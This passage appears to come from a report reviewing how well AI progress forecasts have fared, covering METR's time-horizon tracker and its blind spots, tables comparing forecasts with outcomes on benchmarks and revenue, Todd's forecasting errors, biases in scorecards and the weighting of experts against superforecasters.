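METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project all published new figures in November 2026, so their trackers are still active. For the yearly and occasional reports, the date of the newest data matters more than the publication date. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold between yearly reports.

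Changing one parameter or definition can shift a forecast by many years. METR pointed out in February that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls whether the growth of time horizons speeds up could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, recorded Metaculus forecasts on a single day in October 2022, when the median date was 2028 for a weak definition of AGI and 2040 for a strong one.

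### What trackers miss

Trackers mostly cover publicly available models. METR adds a model to its page only after the company has released it, and only if METR trusts its estimate of the model's time horizon. At the current rate of growth, if a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the best internal horizon could be about 1.8 times the best public one.

Testing a model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, because it runs each task six times, checks for cheating and often has to repair broken tasks. It skips some models, and by mid-August it had no estimate for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the strongest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found on 6 October that the page's last logged update was from 8 May. At the current rate, horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold in those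 five months, so a flat line on the page showed only that METR had not updated it.

Companies also choose which internal records to release. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment irresponsible, and wants companies to compete on openness, as OpenAI and Google have begun to do. Uneven disclosure can mislead people who compare companies. OpenAI published how often its agents fail at real research tasks, while Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. Naam's critique therefore uses hardly any Anthropic data, and he has to consider the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

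A tracker's measure can also become unusable. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and METR has since added much longer tasks. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 became shorter, but the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

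### Where forecasts were too low

The largest errors are in forecasts of what AI would be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

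| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of that year.

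| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
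| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the top score to 24% by the time the survey's organisers updated their reference figures. These forecasters were also unusually optimistic about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

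Even this group expected only about half of the actual revenue. One cause was that the $4.7 billion starting point used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. The old data therefore explains less than a quarter of the error, and most of the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

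Todd scored forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Most LEAP forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year before that date.

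### Where forecasts were about right or too high

Forecasts about the world outside the labs show no such consistent error. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They slightly underestimated how much work people would do with AI's help. In the 2025 survey, they overestimated public concern about AI roughly threefold.

An earlier Metaculus tournament had a similar split. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less.

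The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Many of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as one particular company deal collapsing, so a coin toss is not a fair baseline for these rates. The partial hits deserve some suspicion because the report grades its own predictions.

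Its predictions up to 2024 did best on what AI companies would build and how people would adopt it (75% with half credit). They did worst on hardware (44%), geopolitics (38%) and investment (38%). Many misses were right about the direction but expected the event too soon. For example, one prediction made in 2023 was that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer than a year to happen.

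| Kind of indicator | Usual error |
|---|---|
| Difficult benchmarks and famous mathematics problems | Too low, though the 2025 survey was close on FrontierMath |
| Length of software tasks | Too low |
| Company revenue | Too low for 2025, mixed for 2026 |
| Use of AI at work | Slightly too low |
| GDP and employment | About right so far |
| Public concern | Too high |
| Large deals and political events | Often expected too soon |

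### The two errors Todd names

In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and that rate turned out to be too slow. On the ECI, the older trend was about 6 points a year and the newer one about 14. A forecaster who used the midpoint would have predicted a gain of 20 points over two years instead of 28, and ended up about seven months behind.

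His second error was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale. On the curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, steady progress multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rose from 2% to 4% in six months, a linear extrapolation would soon fall below one that follows the curve.

| Time from now | Adding two points every six months | Doubling the odds every six months |
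|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 8% |
| 1 year | 8% | 14% |
| 2 years | 12% | 40% |
| 3 years | 16% | 73% |

The second method can also fail. Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise quickly once they reached the steep part of the curve. The best score ended the year seven points below the median forecast. A real test can include a block of very hard questions that holds the score down even when models keep improving.

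Todd thinks he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But always trusting the fastest recent trend would be a new mistake, and his revenue forecast for the end of 2026 already looks too high.

### Do scorecards favour questions that AI does well on?

A sceptic can reply that these scorecards mainly cover things AI was likely to do well. Benchmarks need clear answers, and developers train hard on tasks that have them. With more questions about running a café or replacing an accountant, the scorecards might have shown that forecasters expected too much of AI.

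Timing causes a second bias. A question about when AI will do something is settled as soon as AI does it, so forecasts that were too slow can be scored years before forecasts that were too fast. Suppose forecasters predict that ten things will happen in 2030 and are right on average, but three of the ten happen by 2026. A scorecard that year would show three forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast, because the other seven would still be open. The mathematics survey and the Olympiad question both have this problem. Todd's review has it too, because AI could already have passed a forecast for the end of 2026 by October, but no one can know that it fell short until the year is over.

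The 2025 survey largely avoids this second bias, because every question had the same deadline and Epoch AI scored the survey afterwards. It also found the smallest errors on benchmarks. That suggests some of the underestimation elsewhere comes from how people choose and score questions, and some from asking people who were less optimistic about AI. But bias can't explain all of it, because the three benchmark questions from the 2022 tournament asked about scores rather than dates, and superforecasters still gave the results at most a 20% chance.

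### Near indicators and the final date

Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people with short and long timelines scored about equally well. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple extension of the current trend, which anyone can calculate for a benchmark without knowing what score would be enough to automate research.

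People may also think less carefully about distant events. After the tournament, superforecasters answered two questions about the probability of economic growth above 15% in a single year. According to Hadshar, their median answer was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count for 2100.

Still, the record gives some reason to prefer the experts' dates to the superforecasters'. For an "advanced AI" that could, among other things, pass a long Turing test, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the four AI questions in the first table, the experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. One cause, faster progress in language models, explains most of the surprise in those outcomes, so multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would count the same surprise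 four times. A ratio of about 3 is more reasonable. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts' view of AI about 75% of the weight.

The record also weakens some reasons for long timelines more than others. AI's expected difficulty with hard mathematics is no longer a good reason to predict a late date, but slow change in firms and governments still is, because forecasts of little change in GDP and employment have been right so far.

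Company leaders are the only group that Todd found mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Events they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same factor applied to longer forecasts, an event they expect in two years would take two to six years. No scorecard has yet tested their predictions over that length of time.
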